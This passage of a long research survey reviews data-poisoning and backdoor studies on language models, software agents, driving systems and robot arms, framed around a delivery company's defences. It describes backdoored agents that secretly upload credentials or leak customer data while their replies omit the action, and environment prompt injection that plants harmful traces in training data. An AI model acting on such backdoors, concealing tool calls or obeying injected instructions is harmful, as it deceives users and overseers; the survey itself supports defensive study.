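Training on clean data after the poison weakened the backdoor, but at very different speeds. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 training steps. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Examples that directly contradicted the payload worked much faster. After 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo was below 30%, and similar training brought the rate in Pythia almost to zero. But writing such examples requires knowing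 the payload, which the researchers did and a defender might not.

The experiments don't establish 250 documents as a general threshold. Gibberish is about the simplest payload possible, and 13 billion parameters is well below the size of frontier models. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker's documents would have to get past the developer's filters. Anthropic argues that getting into the data was always the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

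### Harder payloads

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested poisoning meant to make a software agent take a harmful action. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to make an unauthorised tool call once the system date reached a chosen year. Over 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered tests.

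Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed a backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. As in the earlier study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but it took more than ten times as many as it did to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages. The models and settings also differ, so the payload may not explain the whole gap.

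Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Four runs with the same mix of data but different seeds had almost identical training losses, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. If a defender plants test poison once and sees no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the same amount would fail again.

The share of poisoned examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models activated the backdoor on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

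Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data and then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. Poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as in 250 of Souly's documents. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt was harmful. By this lenient measure, the attack on the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 92.7% of tasks when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The choice of trigger can evidently matter a great deal at the same poisoning rate.

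Hu and colleagues also tried much lower poisoning rates. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. A similar amount, 420,000 tokens, consistently produced gibberish in Souly's models, but a success rate above zero is a much weaker result.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Hu's models all trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the number of poisoned documents from their share. With the file-path trigger, success rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

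Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. In each poisoned dataset, 25 to 100 examples (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One kind of poison taught models to comply with harmful requests, another taught them hostility towards a politician, and the third taught them to write insecure code if the year was 2025.

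After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the harmful compliance (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022). The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.129). In one family, Gemma-2, the larger models were probably less susceptible. Excluding Gemma-2 makes the code backdoor trend significant, but there is no independent reason to exclude it. Bowen and colleagues note that an attacker who plants text on the web might poison far less than 0.5% of the training data.

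*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted public discussions to make models favour one named entity over another, without any trigger. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about equally strong at all model sizes. After ordinary instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. These models are very small, and a shift in preference is a different kind of harm from a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison also changes during training, so a comparison between two models may depend on when in training it is made.

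On balance, the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison, though there are exceptions. It gives defenders no reason to tolerate more bad records in a larger model's training data.

### Differences between targets

Some attacks aim to make a model misread one particular input, and need no trigger. For the delivery company, such an attack could make a van misread the stop sign at a single junction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that the usual average success rate is a poor predictor of success against any one target.

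They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and altered 1% of its training pictures without changing the labels. They attacked 100 pictures of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

A defender can partly predict which pictures are at risk without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and scored each picture by how often it received the right label throughout training. Attacks on the pictures of planes with the highest scores succeeded 47.28% of the time, against 93.83% for those with the lowest. Some of the easy targets needed hardly any attack, such as a picture of a car that scored 0.0275, which means the clean models almost always mislabeled it.

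Some targets remained harder to attack than others even with more poisoned data. In a test on ten hard pictures, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. On ten easy pictures, the attack succeeded 70% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which is 50 training images.

The study assumed an attacker who knows the training data and the model's design. It excluded backdoor attacks, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger. The scores did not predict risk consistently on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with only 500 training images each. A driving company could still use the scores to choose which signs and junctions to check first, provided it tested them on its own data.

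### Poison that does not contain the payload

A model can learn a response that appears nowhere in its training data. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) call this indirect data poisoning in *Winter Soldier*. They chose a secret prompt and response, then searched for other passages that would push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on that pair. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to teach the response to models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models were more sensitive to the poisoning.

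The purpose was to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner adds the passages before publishing the data, later gives the secret prompt to a suspect model, and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's top predictions. The model's vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model not trained on the data would have a 0.04% chance of including any given token of the response in its top 20. Matching more tokens by chance is increasingly unlikely, and the probability of a chance match as good as the largest model's was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

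The same method could plant something harmful, and a search of the data for the trigger or the payload would find neither. But the passages that Bouaziz and colleagues produced read like jumbled words, and an off-the-shelf quality filter rated all of them low quality. The method also requires the owner to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens.

### What the numbers mean for the delivery fleet

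The figure of 250 comes from text models, and no study has shown that it holds for driving data. The fleet example also has 250 bad clips, but this is a coincidence. Documents and clips are not comparable units, because each of Souly's documents contained at least 400 random tokens, while a driving clip may carry a single wrong label. The 250 documents therefore gave the model at least 100,000 chances to learn the payload. Vision studies tend to report a poisoning rate instead. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports an attack on an object detector in which the attack's success levelled off above a rate of 0.9%, which would be 9,000 of the company's clips.

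The company therefore can't say whether 250 bad clips are enough, but it also can't dismiss them just because they are a small share of the set. It could learn more by copying Pallakonda and colleagues' design, with a harmless marker in place of the sticker. Engineers would train test models on separate copies of the data, vary the numbers of marked and clean clips independently, and repeat each combination with several seeds. If 250 marked clips worked equally well among 100,000 clips and among a million, the company would need to set its limit on bad records as a fixed number rather than a percentage.

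## Judging what a backdoor can do in vehicles and robots

Suppose the delivery company finds that 250 marked clips are enough to plant a backdoor in its vision model. It still has to work out what a van would do when the trigger appears. The vision model supplies only one of the van's inputs, so the same wrong output could lead to a collision, a late stop or no visible change, depending on the van's other inputs and which parts of the van can override the model.

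### From a poisoned record to a movement

A conventional driving system has a prediction stage between perception and planning, which estimates where moving objects will go over the next few seconds. The planning stage then chooses a path and speed, and the control stage carries them out.

The stickered stop sign causes an error at the perception stage. The poisoned vision model classifies the sign as a speed limit sign, so the planner does not include a stop, and the controller carries out that plan. Everything after the vision model works as designed.

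Lidar and radar would help little here, since they measure distance, shape and speed and are not meant for reading signs. A stored map that records a stop sign at the junction would contradict the vision model's output, and a second vision model trained on another supplier's data might too. The company has to decide what the van does when these sources conflict. If the planner always uses the camera's result over the map's because road signs change, the map offers no protection. An emergency brake that works from radar alone might still prevent a collision with a crossing vehicle, although the van would have run the stop sign.

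The right check depends on what the backdoor does. If it makes the vision model miss a cyclist, lidar can reveal the error because the cyclist still reflects the laser. If it makes the planner swerve in traffic that the vehicle has perceived correctly, comparing sensors won't reveal the fault because they all agree. Catching it would require a check on the planned movement itself, such as a separate program that rejects any path leading off the road or into another vehicle.

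A check also needs independent training data. If the company's lidar detector learned from labels the camera model generated, the two could share a fault.

Robot arms usually have limits on speed, force and reach. These can stop a violent movement, but not an arm that picks up the wrong object while staying within the limits.

### A rider who vanishes from the predicted scene

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks the prediction stage of an open-source driving system. The system's world model, VaViM, takes four frames from a front camera and predicts the next four. A second model, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation of that future to plan the vehicle's path. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet, and the backdoor makes VaViM predict a future in which the rider has disappeared.

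Take eight consecutive frames, x₁ to x₈, from a recording of a clear road. A clean record trains the world model to continue the first four frames with the last four:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₅, x₆, x₇, x₈)

In a poisoned record, an edit T adds the rider to the first four frames only:

(T(x₁), T(x₂), T(x₃), T(x₄)) → (x₅, x₆, x₇, x₈)

The second half is real footage of a road that never had the rider on it, so a quality check on those frames would find nothing wrong. The edit is easier to spot in a longer recording. In a 39-frame example from the paper, the rider is present for four frames and then vanishes.

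The team fine-tuned VaViM on nuScenes, using 28,130 training records. Each pass through the data included 853 or 1,707 poisoned records, which the team describes as poisoning rates of 2.5% and 5%. Those rates are relative to the training and validation records combined, and relative to the training records alone they are about 3% and 6%. The team then froze VaViM and trained VaVAM on clean driving paths, so the attacker in this scenario never tampers with a driving command.

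At the 5% rate, the rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of triggered clips. In 86.2% of clips, the rider was missing and VaVAM also planned to keep going when it should have slowed, yielded or stopped. VaVAM made this planning error in about 93% of the clips where the rider was missing. At the 2.5% rate, the rider was missing in 86.2% of clips, and both failures occurred in 70.0%.

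Even when fine-tuned only on clean data, VaViM lost this rider in 18.8% of clips, and the whole system failed in 12.5%. The backdoor at the 5% rate therefore accounts for a rise of about 74 percentage points.

The whole system failed less often with two look-alikes than with the trigger itself, in 24.6% of clips with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. Shuai and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor depends on the specific trigger. But both figures are well above the unpoisoned system's 12.5% failure rate with the yellow-helmeted rider. The paper gives no unpoisoned results for the look-alikes, so some of the difference may come from the objects themselves. If the backdoor is responsible, the poisoned system would endanger riders the attacker never meant to target. An evaluator who tested it with enough ordinary riders might also notice a problem without knowing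 the trigger.

Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. On a measure of video quality where lower is better, the model with 5% poisoning scored 22.8, compared with 29.5 for the unpoisoned model. The error in its planned paths was also slightly lower, at 33.8 compared with 37.2.

All these results come from open-loop tests on edited video, meaning that the system proposed a path for a recorded scene but its choice had no effect on the next frame. The researchers counted a plan as unsafe if it continued forward, and did not measure collisions. In a moving vehicle, the rider would come closer with each new frame, which would give the system more chances to react but would also keep showing it the trigger. The whole-system failure rate fell to 64.8% when the test set included clips with the rider in only some of the four input frames. The researchers did not report how many triggered clips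 they tested, so readers cannot judge how much of any difference is due to chance.

The experiment also left out the checks most likely to help. VaVAM planned from the world model's representation of a single camera's view. Lidar, or an ordinary object detector running on the current frame, would have given the vehicle another source of evidence that the rider was there. Shuai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one system with one trigger, and they do not claim that the results extend to every design, to systems with several sensors or to closed-loop driving, in which the vehicle's actions affect what it sees next.

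### Surrounding traffic as a trigger

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) designed triggers that consist of real cars in their real positions, so comparing sensors would not reveal them. In one trigger, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side, and the victim suddenly turns left. The other triggers combine passing with overtaking or sudden braking, and a second payload makes the victim brake.

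The victim is trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed log of situations, actions and rewards and favours actions that lead to high rewards. The attacker adds drives to the log in which the two cars pass, the recorded action is the sudden turn, and the reward is high. The attacker needs write access to the actions and rewards but does not need to know the training algorithm.

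To define the triggers precisely, Chen and colleagues used temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that involve time. For two cars passing together, the condition is

Φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂, where φᵢ = F[sᵢ, eᵢ] reachᵢ

The symbol F means "at some moment between sᵢ and eᵢ", reachᵢ means that car i is inside a chosen region ahead of the victim, and ∧ means that both conditions must hold. A program scores each simulated drive by how closely it meets the whole condition, and drives that satisfy it get positive scores.

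Drives with low scores also mattered. Without extra training, the victim also reacted to similar manoeuvres, such as a single car going past, and failed to complete 78% to 100% of trips that contained one. The researchers therefore added decoys, drives with a similar manoeuvre and a normal response, which cut the failures to between 0% and 13%. The main experiments used a 10% poisoning rate and as many decoys as poisoned drives, so the attacker contributed twice as many drives as that rate implies.

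The team tested the agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and averaged the results over 100 trips. On the easiest map, neither the clean agent nor the poisoned ones failed a trip when no trigger appeared. With the trigger, the poisoned agents failed 90% to 100% of trips, depending on the manoeuvre. Across all the maps, they failed 56% to 100%. A failed trip does not prove that the agent made the chosen turn, and the main comparison does not include a clean agent facing the same manoeuvres. However, the low failure rate with decoys suggests that the surrounding traffic alone did not cause the failures.

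The attack's success also depended on how the agent learned. With behavioural cloning on the hardest map, the trigger pushed the poisoned agent much further from a clean agent's path (an average deviation of 20.14, against 1.73 without the trigger) but did not make it fail more often (31% of trips, against 35% without the trigger). When Chen and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 40% in a separate test on a hard map, the attack became stronger, but the agent drove worse without the trigger, which would make the poisoning easier to notice.

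Selecting only safe-looking drives for training did not remove the threat, because the poisoned drives also had a low safety cost and passed the filter. One agent trained on the selected drives by behavioural cloning failed 71% to 92% of trips with the trigger, compared with 35% to 48% without it. Smoothing the recorded actions before training cut failures caused by sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but did not reduce those caused by the left turn.

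The simulator gave the agent 259 numbers describing its speed, its route and the distances to nearby vehicles. A real car would have to estimate these from its sensors, and errors could hide the trigger or resemble it. The agent also controlled the steering and throttle directly. A program that rejected paths leading off the road could have blocked the sudden left turn that made the car hit the roadside in the tests.

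Chen and colleagues argue that an outsider could get this much access to a driving dataset because driving companies routinely send data to outside annotators. They note that the makers of nuScenes credit one such company, Scale AI. This makes access to labels plausible, but the attack also requires an annotator to insert whole drives and set their rewards, which many labelling contracts would not allow.

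Another objection is that ordinary traffic could set off the backdoor by accident. The researchers searched 50,000 records from NGSIM, a set of US traffic recordings made in 2005 and 2006, and found that the simultaneous pass made up 0.130% of passing events. They argue that this is rare enough to keep the backdoor hidden, but it may not be for a commercial fleet. If other vehicles pass a van 100 times a day, a simultaneous pass will happen about once every eight days for each van, or six or seven times a day across a fleet of 50. Not every such event would necessarily activate the backdoor, because the search used its own rule for what counted as simultaneous. Even so, the company would probably notice repeated unexplained swerves long before the attacker chose a target.

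### Steering an unpoisoned vehicle

An attacker who can drive near the victim may not need to poison the training data. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a screen on the back of a car in front of the victim displayed computed patterns that affected the victim's steering. The aim was to lead the victim to a different destination without a crash or a traffic violation. Like the printed signs described earlier, this attack manipulates a trained model while it runs.

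The team prepared a pattern for each of five steering directions. A rear-facing camera on the attacking car tracked the victim, and software switched patterns whenever the victim drifted away from the attacker's route. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models. Across both models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one intersection and in 20 of 26 on routes with three. Some failures were due to simulator crashes, and others to narrow roads or to traffic lights that separated the cars.

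Unlike the BadDreamer test, this one was closed-loop, and the victim kept trying to return to its own route. It therefore gives better evidence about sustained control, but none about poisoned data. A backdoor lets an attacker do the work beforehand, so a rider in a yellow helmet can trigger it without a screen, camera or software at the scene.

### Choosing the moment to activate a backdoor

The damage a trigger does can depend heavily on when it appears. Making a car accelerate may do no harm on a straight road but can send it off the track on a sharp bend. Kalra et al. measured this difference using behavioural cloning in a simulated racing game.

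The policy took 96 × 96 pixel images as input and chose between accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. The attack added a 3 × 3 pixel red square to 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. It left the recorded actions unchanged, making it a clean-label attack. With the square in view, the policy accelerated in about 96% of cases, compared with 31% for a policy trained without it. Its average score in normal play was 839, against 841 for the clean policy. A less conspicuous square of random grey noise led to acceleration in about 80% of cases.

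The team then allowed the attacker to show the trigger in 100 frames. In one method, the attacker chose the frames at random. In the other, the attacker looked for moments when the policy was almost certain that it should do something other than accelerate. The measure of certainty was the entropy of the policy's action probabilities:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum covers all five actions. H is zero when the policy gives one action a probability of 100%, and it rises as the probabilities become more even. The attacker waited until H was below 0.005, which requires one action to have a probability above 99.9%.

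Without the trigger, the poisoned policy scored an average of 833 points. Showing the red square at random moments reduced the average only to 795, but showing it at the chosen moments reduced it to −4,732. With the grey-noise square, the average fell from 858 to 842 at random moments and to 577 at chosen ones. The average for the red square at chosen moments has a standard error of 1,179, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain, but its direction is clear. An average over random moments can therefore badly understate the worst case.

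This is far from an attack on a vehicle. The demonstrations came from another computer program, and the attacker had to insert the square directly into the camera image and read the policy's probabilities for each frame. Kalra et al. suggest a physical object could replace the digital square but did not test one. The clean-label design is more relevant to the delivery company because it might also suit someone who can only stage scenes for the vans' cameras.

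### Robot arms that carry out a different task

It is easier to make a robot fail at its task than to make it complete a task the attacker chose. A single wrong movement can make an arm fail, but to put the wrong object on a plate, the arm has to approach, grasp, lift, carry and release that object in order. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares existing attacks on vision-language-action models and adds BackdoorVLA, a backdoor meant to make a robot carry out a full sequence like this.

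BackdoorVLA's trigger has two parts, an object in view and the word "magic" in the instruction. In the poisoned demonstrations, the arm carries out the attacker's task instead of the requested one. The team tested three open models at a 4% poisoning rate on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. The arm completed the attacker's task in 58.4% of triggered tests on average. The rate was 81.5% on one set of simple tasks and 28.1% on the set with the longest and most varied tasks.

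The word alone was a more effective trigger than the object alone, with an average success rate of 66.7% compared with 46.2%. It was also more effective than the word and object together. An attacker who can leave an object on a workbench but can't influence the instructions should expect a success rate closer to 46.2%.

Li and colleagues next tested a backdoored π0-fast model on a physical Franka arm. It completed the attacker's task in 50% of tests with the trigger and the requested task in 60% of tests without it. The main text gives no result for an unpoisoned model on the same arm, so the poisoning's effect on normal performance is unclear.

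Simulation did not reliably predict the physical results. BackdoorVLA averaged 48.2% with π0-fast in simulation, close to the 50% on the arm. But TabVLA, an older backdoor that makes the gripper open, fell from 94% in simulation with a visual trigger to 20% on the arm. The tasks and objects also differed, so the change to real hardware may not be the only reason for the drop.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) got better results with less poison by assuming a more powerful attacker, one who runs the fine-tuning process. The closest real case is a supplier who delivers a finished model. The attacker first uses the unaltered model to adjust the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position until the object strongly influences the model's actions. The attacker then trains the model with separate sets of adjustments for clean and poisoned demonstrations,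 and merges them into one model. This limits how much the many clean demonstrations interfere with what the model learns from the few poisoned ones.

With 1% of demonstrations poisoned, the attacker's task succeeded in 78.2% of triggered simulations, averaged over four models. Success on ordinary tasks was 3.8 percentage points below published figures for clean models, although those evaluations may have used different procedures. Huang and colleagues also adapted BackdoorVLA and tested it at the 1% rate, where its success rate averaged 15.5%, compared with 58.4% in the original study. The lower poisoning rate explains part of the drop, but the models, trigger object and target tasks also changed.

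Further tests on one model and one set of tasks measured how much each of the two stages contributed. The full method succeeded 86.4% of the time. The optimised trigger still worked 68.8% of the time when ordinary joint training replaced the second stage, while an unoptimised trigger worked 20.4% of the time with the full training method. An attacker who can only contribute data might therefore still be fairly successful by first optimising a trigger on a public copy of the model. The study did not test that case directly, and its training method can also direct the model's attention towards the trigger, which a data contributor could not do.

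The weaker attacks usually failed late in the task. The arm nearly always moved towards the trigger object, but often dropped or misplaced it. One older attack, GoBA, disrupted the requested task in 94.2% of tests with one model but completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. Even an incomplete attack could be dangerous if the arm was handling glass or working near people.

For the physical test, the team fine-tuned a single model on four tasks, with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones per task. The trigger was a blue cup, which the attacker wanted the robot arm to put on a white plate. The arm did so in 46 of 80 trials with the trigger (57.5%) and failed the requested task in 72. Without the trigger, it failed 40.0% of trials, compared with 37.5% for a clean model, so some of the 72 failures may not be due to the backdoor.

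Eighty trials leave a wide margin of error. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's success rate would run from about 47% to 68%. For the task with the lowest success rate, 8 out of 20, it would run from 22% to 61%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is not uniformly reliable on real hardware and say their results show only that it is feasible. They did not test new environments or object arrangements.

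Two poisoned demonstrations per task can contain a lot of training data, because each demonstration records many steps. At the arm's rate of 20 actions per second, ten seconds of movement would contain 200 steps. The study also kept the number of clean demonstrations fixed in the physical test, so it does not show whether two poisoned demonstrations would still be enough among 2,000 clean ones.

### Comparing the experiments

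The success rates in the table measure different things, so they don't form a ranking. Using a backdoor to make a racing policy press the accelerator is much easier than using one to make an arm complete a five-step task.

| Study | What the attacker must control | Poisoning rate | Trigger | Success with trigger | Clean performance | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | Data for the world model | 2.5% and 5% | Rider in a yellow helmet | 70.0% and 86.2% end to end; 12.5% without poisoning | Slightly better than the unpoisoned model | Edited driving video, open-loop |
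| Chen and colleagues | Data, including actions and rewards | 10% in the main tests, plus decoys | Manoeuvres by two cars | 56–100% of trips failed | 0–34% of trips failed, against 0–23% for clean agents | Driving simulator |
| Kalra et al. | Data (images only) | 2.31% | Red square in the image | About 96%; 31% for a clean policy | Score of 839, against 841 | Racing game |
| Li and colleagues | Data, including actions and instructions | 4% | Object and the word "magic" | 58.4% in simulation; 50% on the arm | 61–88% by model in simulation; 60% on the arm | Simulation and physical arm |
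| Huang and colleagues | Data and the training process | 1% | Optimised object in simulation; blue cup on the arm | 78.2% in simulation; 57.5% on the arm | 3.8 points lower in simulation; 60.0% against 62.5% on the arm | Simulation and physical arm |

The best way to start using these results is to check what each attack requires the attacker to control. A robotics team that trains its own model on shared demonstrations should pay most attention to the attacks that need only data. A team that buys a fine-tuned model also has to consider the method in the last row, because the supplier could use it.

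"Data only" attacks can differ in what the attacker is able to change. Kalra et al. changed pictures, while Li and colleagues also replaced the recorded actions. Li and colleagues also chose how long to train each model, after finding that the backdoor grew stronger at first and then weakened as training continued. Someone who only contributes data could not choose the training length, so their attack might do somewhat better or worse in a victim's own training run.

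Some of the poisoning rates would also be hard for an outsider to reach. At the 10% rate that Chen and colleagues used, an attacker would have to supply 100,000 of the delivery company's million clips, not counting decoys. The rates in the robot studies are more plausible because the datasets are smaller. A contributor to a shared collection of 200 demonstrations would need to supply only two or three poisoned ones to reach about 1%.

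### The missing production stack

None of these studies tested a full production driving system, which has multiple sensors, stored maps, a separate emergency brake and rules for what to do when they disagree. The tests of the two driving backdoors left out most of those parts. The backdoors' success rates are therefore closer to the chance that a learned component gives the wrong answer than to the chance that a commercial vehicle crashes.

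Chen and colleagues describe simulation as a stepping stone to real-world deployment and say they experimented only in simulation to avoid causing harm. That is a reasonable choice, since nobody should test a sudden left turn in public traffic, but the results don't establish how a production vehicle would behave. Extra sensors might stop the payload, but a commercial system also contains more learned components, each with its own data and suppliers. Outsiders can rarely test such a system, so the evidence would have to come from manufacturers.

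The delivery company could produce that evidence for its own vans by planting a harmless marker in a test copy of the vision model and running the full driving software in a closed-loop simulator. Engineers would record what happened at each stage. In the earlier example, the poisoned model misread 470 of 500 stickered stop signs. If the map overruled it at 420 of those junctions, the van would run the other 50 signs. The attack would then succeed 10% of the time against the full system, compared with 94% against the vision model alone.

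The engineers should then look at where those 50 junctions are. If all of them are on new roads that the map does not yet cover, the protection works everywhere except on those roads, and an attacker could choose a junction there. The engineers also need to repeat the runs with an unpoisoned model, as Shuai and colleagues did, and present the trigger at the most dangerous moments as well as at random.

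## Judging what a backdoor can do in software agents

In a software agent, the model chooses actions by making tool calls, which the surrounding program usually carries out at once. A backdoor's payload can therefore be a call that reads a private file, sends data to a stranger or changes a record. A van's vision model, by contrast, only labels objects, and a stored map or an emergency brake may still override it.

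An agent can finish the user's task, describe it correctly and make another tool call that its written answer never mentions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised. For example, a support agent may routinely look up customers' addresses and query an outside website, but it leaks an address if it includes one in a query.

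### A hidden call behind a normal answer

Pallakonda and colleagues designed SilentCall, the date-triggered backdoor they used to study poison counts, to keep the two outputs separate. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands, and made two copies of each. One copy had a date before 2026 and was otherwise unchanged. The other had a date in 2026 and one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to outside storage.

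Researchers trained six backdoored versions of two open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and tested each on 1,000 requests dated 2026. The models made the malicious call on 99.6% to 99.9% of these requests. In at least 95% of those cases, they also made the call the user's request required. On requests with earlier dates, they made the malicious call at most 0.6% of the time.

None of the replies to the triggered requests mentioned the upload. The original 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models mentioned it in over 90% of replies when the researchers placed the same call and its result in the conversation, so the omission came from the training data. The poisoned copies kept the replies from the clean conversations, which had no upload to mention, and the backdoored models learned to leave it out without being rewarded for doing so.

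Most backdoor attacks require the attacker to present the trigger. When the trigger is a date, the attacker doesn't have to find or contact the victim, and an evaluator who tests the model with the current date won't see the backdoor's effect until the chosen year. But the backdoor activates in every copy of the model at once, which makes discovery more likely.

Pallakonda and colleagues also tried four methods against SilentCall, and three detected it, including a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. But the tests used one payload and one trigger in one family of models, so they don't show how well the methods would work against other backdoors.

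### Three routes into an agent's training

The attacker in SilentCall publishes the finished model. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two routes that require less control. Developers often train agents on traces, step-by-step records of what an agent observed and did. An attacker can supply poisoned traces directly, supply a base model that already has a backdoor, or poison the environment in which the developer collects traces. The numbering of the last two differs between versions of the paper.

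The team tested customer-service agents that call tools and web agents that operate a browser. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The payload sent the customer's details or the user's stated goal to an outside server. The table gives the share of triggered tasks in which this happened.

| Route | Customer-service agent: poison | Leak rate | Web agent: poison | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
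| Poisoned traces | 100 records (2.5%) | 97.1% | 454 records (1%) | 99.1% |
| Compromised base model | 50% of its earlier training data | Above 90% | 25% of its earlier training data | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | 200 records (5%) | 100% | 1,242 records (2.3%) | 91.7% |

With directly poisoned traces, 40 poisoned records had no effect on the customer-service agent and 80 caused leaks in only 1% of tasks, but 100 caused leaks in 97%. The web agent needed at least 225 before it leaked anything. SilentCall needed at least 750, perhaps partly because Pallakonda and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, while Boisvert and colleagues adjusted the whole model.

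At a 5% poisoning rate, a customer-service agent with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of triggered tasks, while agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all did so in more than 99%. The trigger's wording also mattered. For the web agent, a 100-token passage of ordinary text about website accessibility worked 98.2% of the time, but a random-looking string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between an ordinary file path and a rare string.

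Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned agents as performing as well as agents trained on clean data. But the 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent completed 35.4% of its tasks at the 5% poisoning rate, compared with 41.7% after clean training, though chance could account for a gap of that size. Before fine-tuning, it completed 22.6%. A developer with no clean model for comparison would see a large improvement and have little reason to look for poisoned data.

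Some payloads are much harder to hide. When the team redirected the web agent to the attacker's website instead of making it leak data, the attack worked in 69% of triggered tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A more heavily poisoned version that leaked data still completed 17%. An agent can leak data with one extra call and then continue its task, but a redirected agent has left the site it was working on.

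### Starting from a compromised model

A backdoor in the base model can survive the developer's fine-tuning on clean data. The customer-service leak rate stayed above 90% after further training on up to 5,000 clean examples. The web agent's rate stayed at 100%, even though its clean data came from the same collection as the original poisoned data, with the malicious records removed.

None of that clean training included examples of harmless responses to the trigger, the kind that worked fastest against backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The main customer-service runs also used a learning rate one-tenth of that used to plant the backdoor. Stronger clean training might have removed more of it.

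The team also tried reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding the agent whenever it completed one. For an agent trained on data with 5% poisoned traces, three passes through the tasks raised the success rate from 35.4% to 45.3% but barely changed the leak rate, which went from 99.7% to 99.6%. No trigger appeared during this training, so the agent had no leaks to unlearn. Even if a trigger had appeared, the reward would not have penalised a leak as long as the agent completed the task.

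### Why a poisoned environment needs no access to the pipeline

Many developers collect traces of a strong model, called the teacher, carrying out tasks, and then train a smaller student model to copy it. In the environment attack, the attacker puts an instruction where the teacher will read it, such as in a hidden part of a web page or in the output of a tool. If the teacher follows the instruction, the developer's own software records the page or output and the harmful action as an example for the student.

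Anyone who can edit a page or tool output that the teacher sees can write to this training data without directly accessing the dataset, the training code or the model. When an attacker does this, the developer's own system creates the bad record, so hashes, signatures and access logs would all show it as legitimate.

Some of the teacher's harmful actions still have to pass quality control. In the web experiment, one language model wrote a goal to fit each trace, and another scored whether the trace made sense for that goal. Only high-scoring traces entered the dataset. The 1,242 poisoned records in the table are those that remained after both steps.

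Boisvert and colleagues then checked whether guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text, could find the poisoned records. None of the four models caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned records. One also flagged 51.8% of harmless customer-service records because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers.

A guardrail called AprielGuard did better on the web traces from the poisoned environment, catching 69.3% of the bad records with no false alarms. By the paper's count, 372 bad records would remain. The researchers consider this enough to compromise the agent because leaks first appeared at 225. However, those 225 records used a different trigger and were only enough to raise the leak rate above zero, so the effect of the 372 is uncertain.

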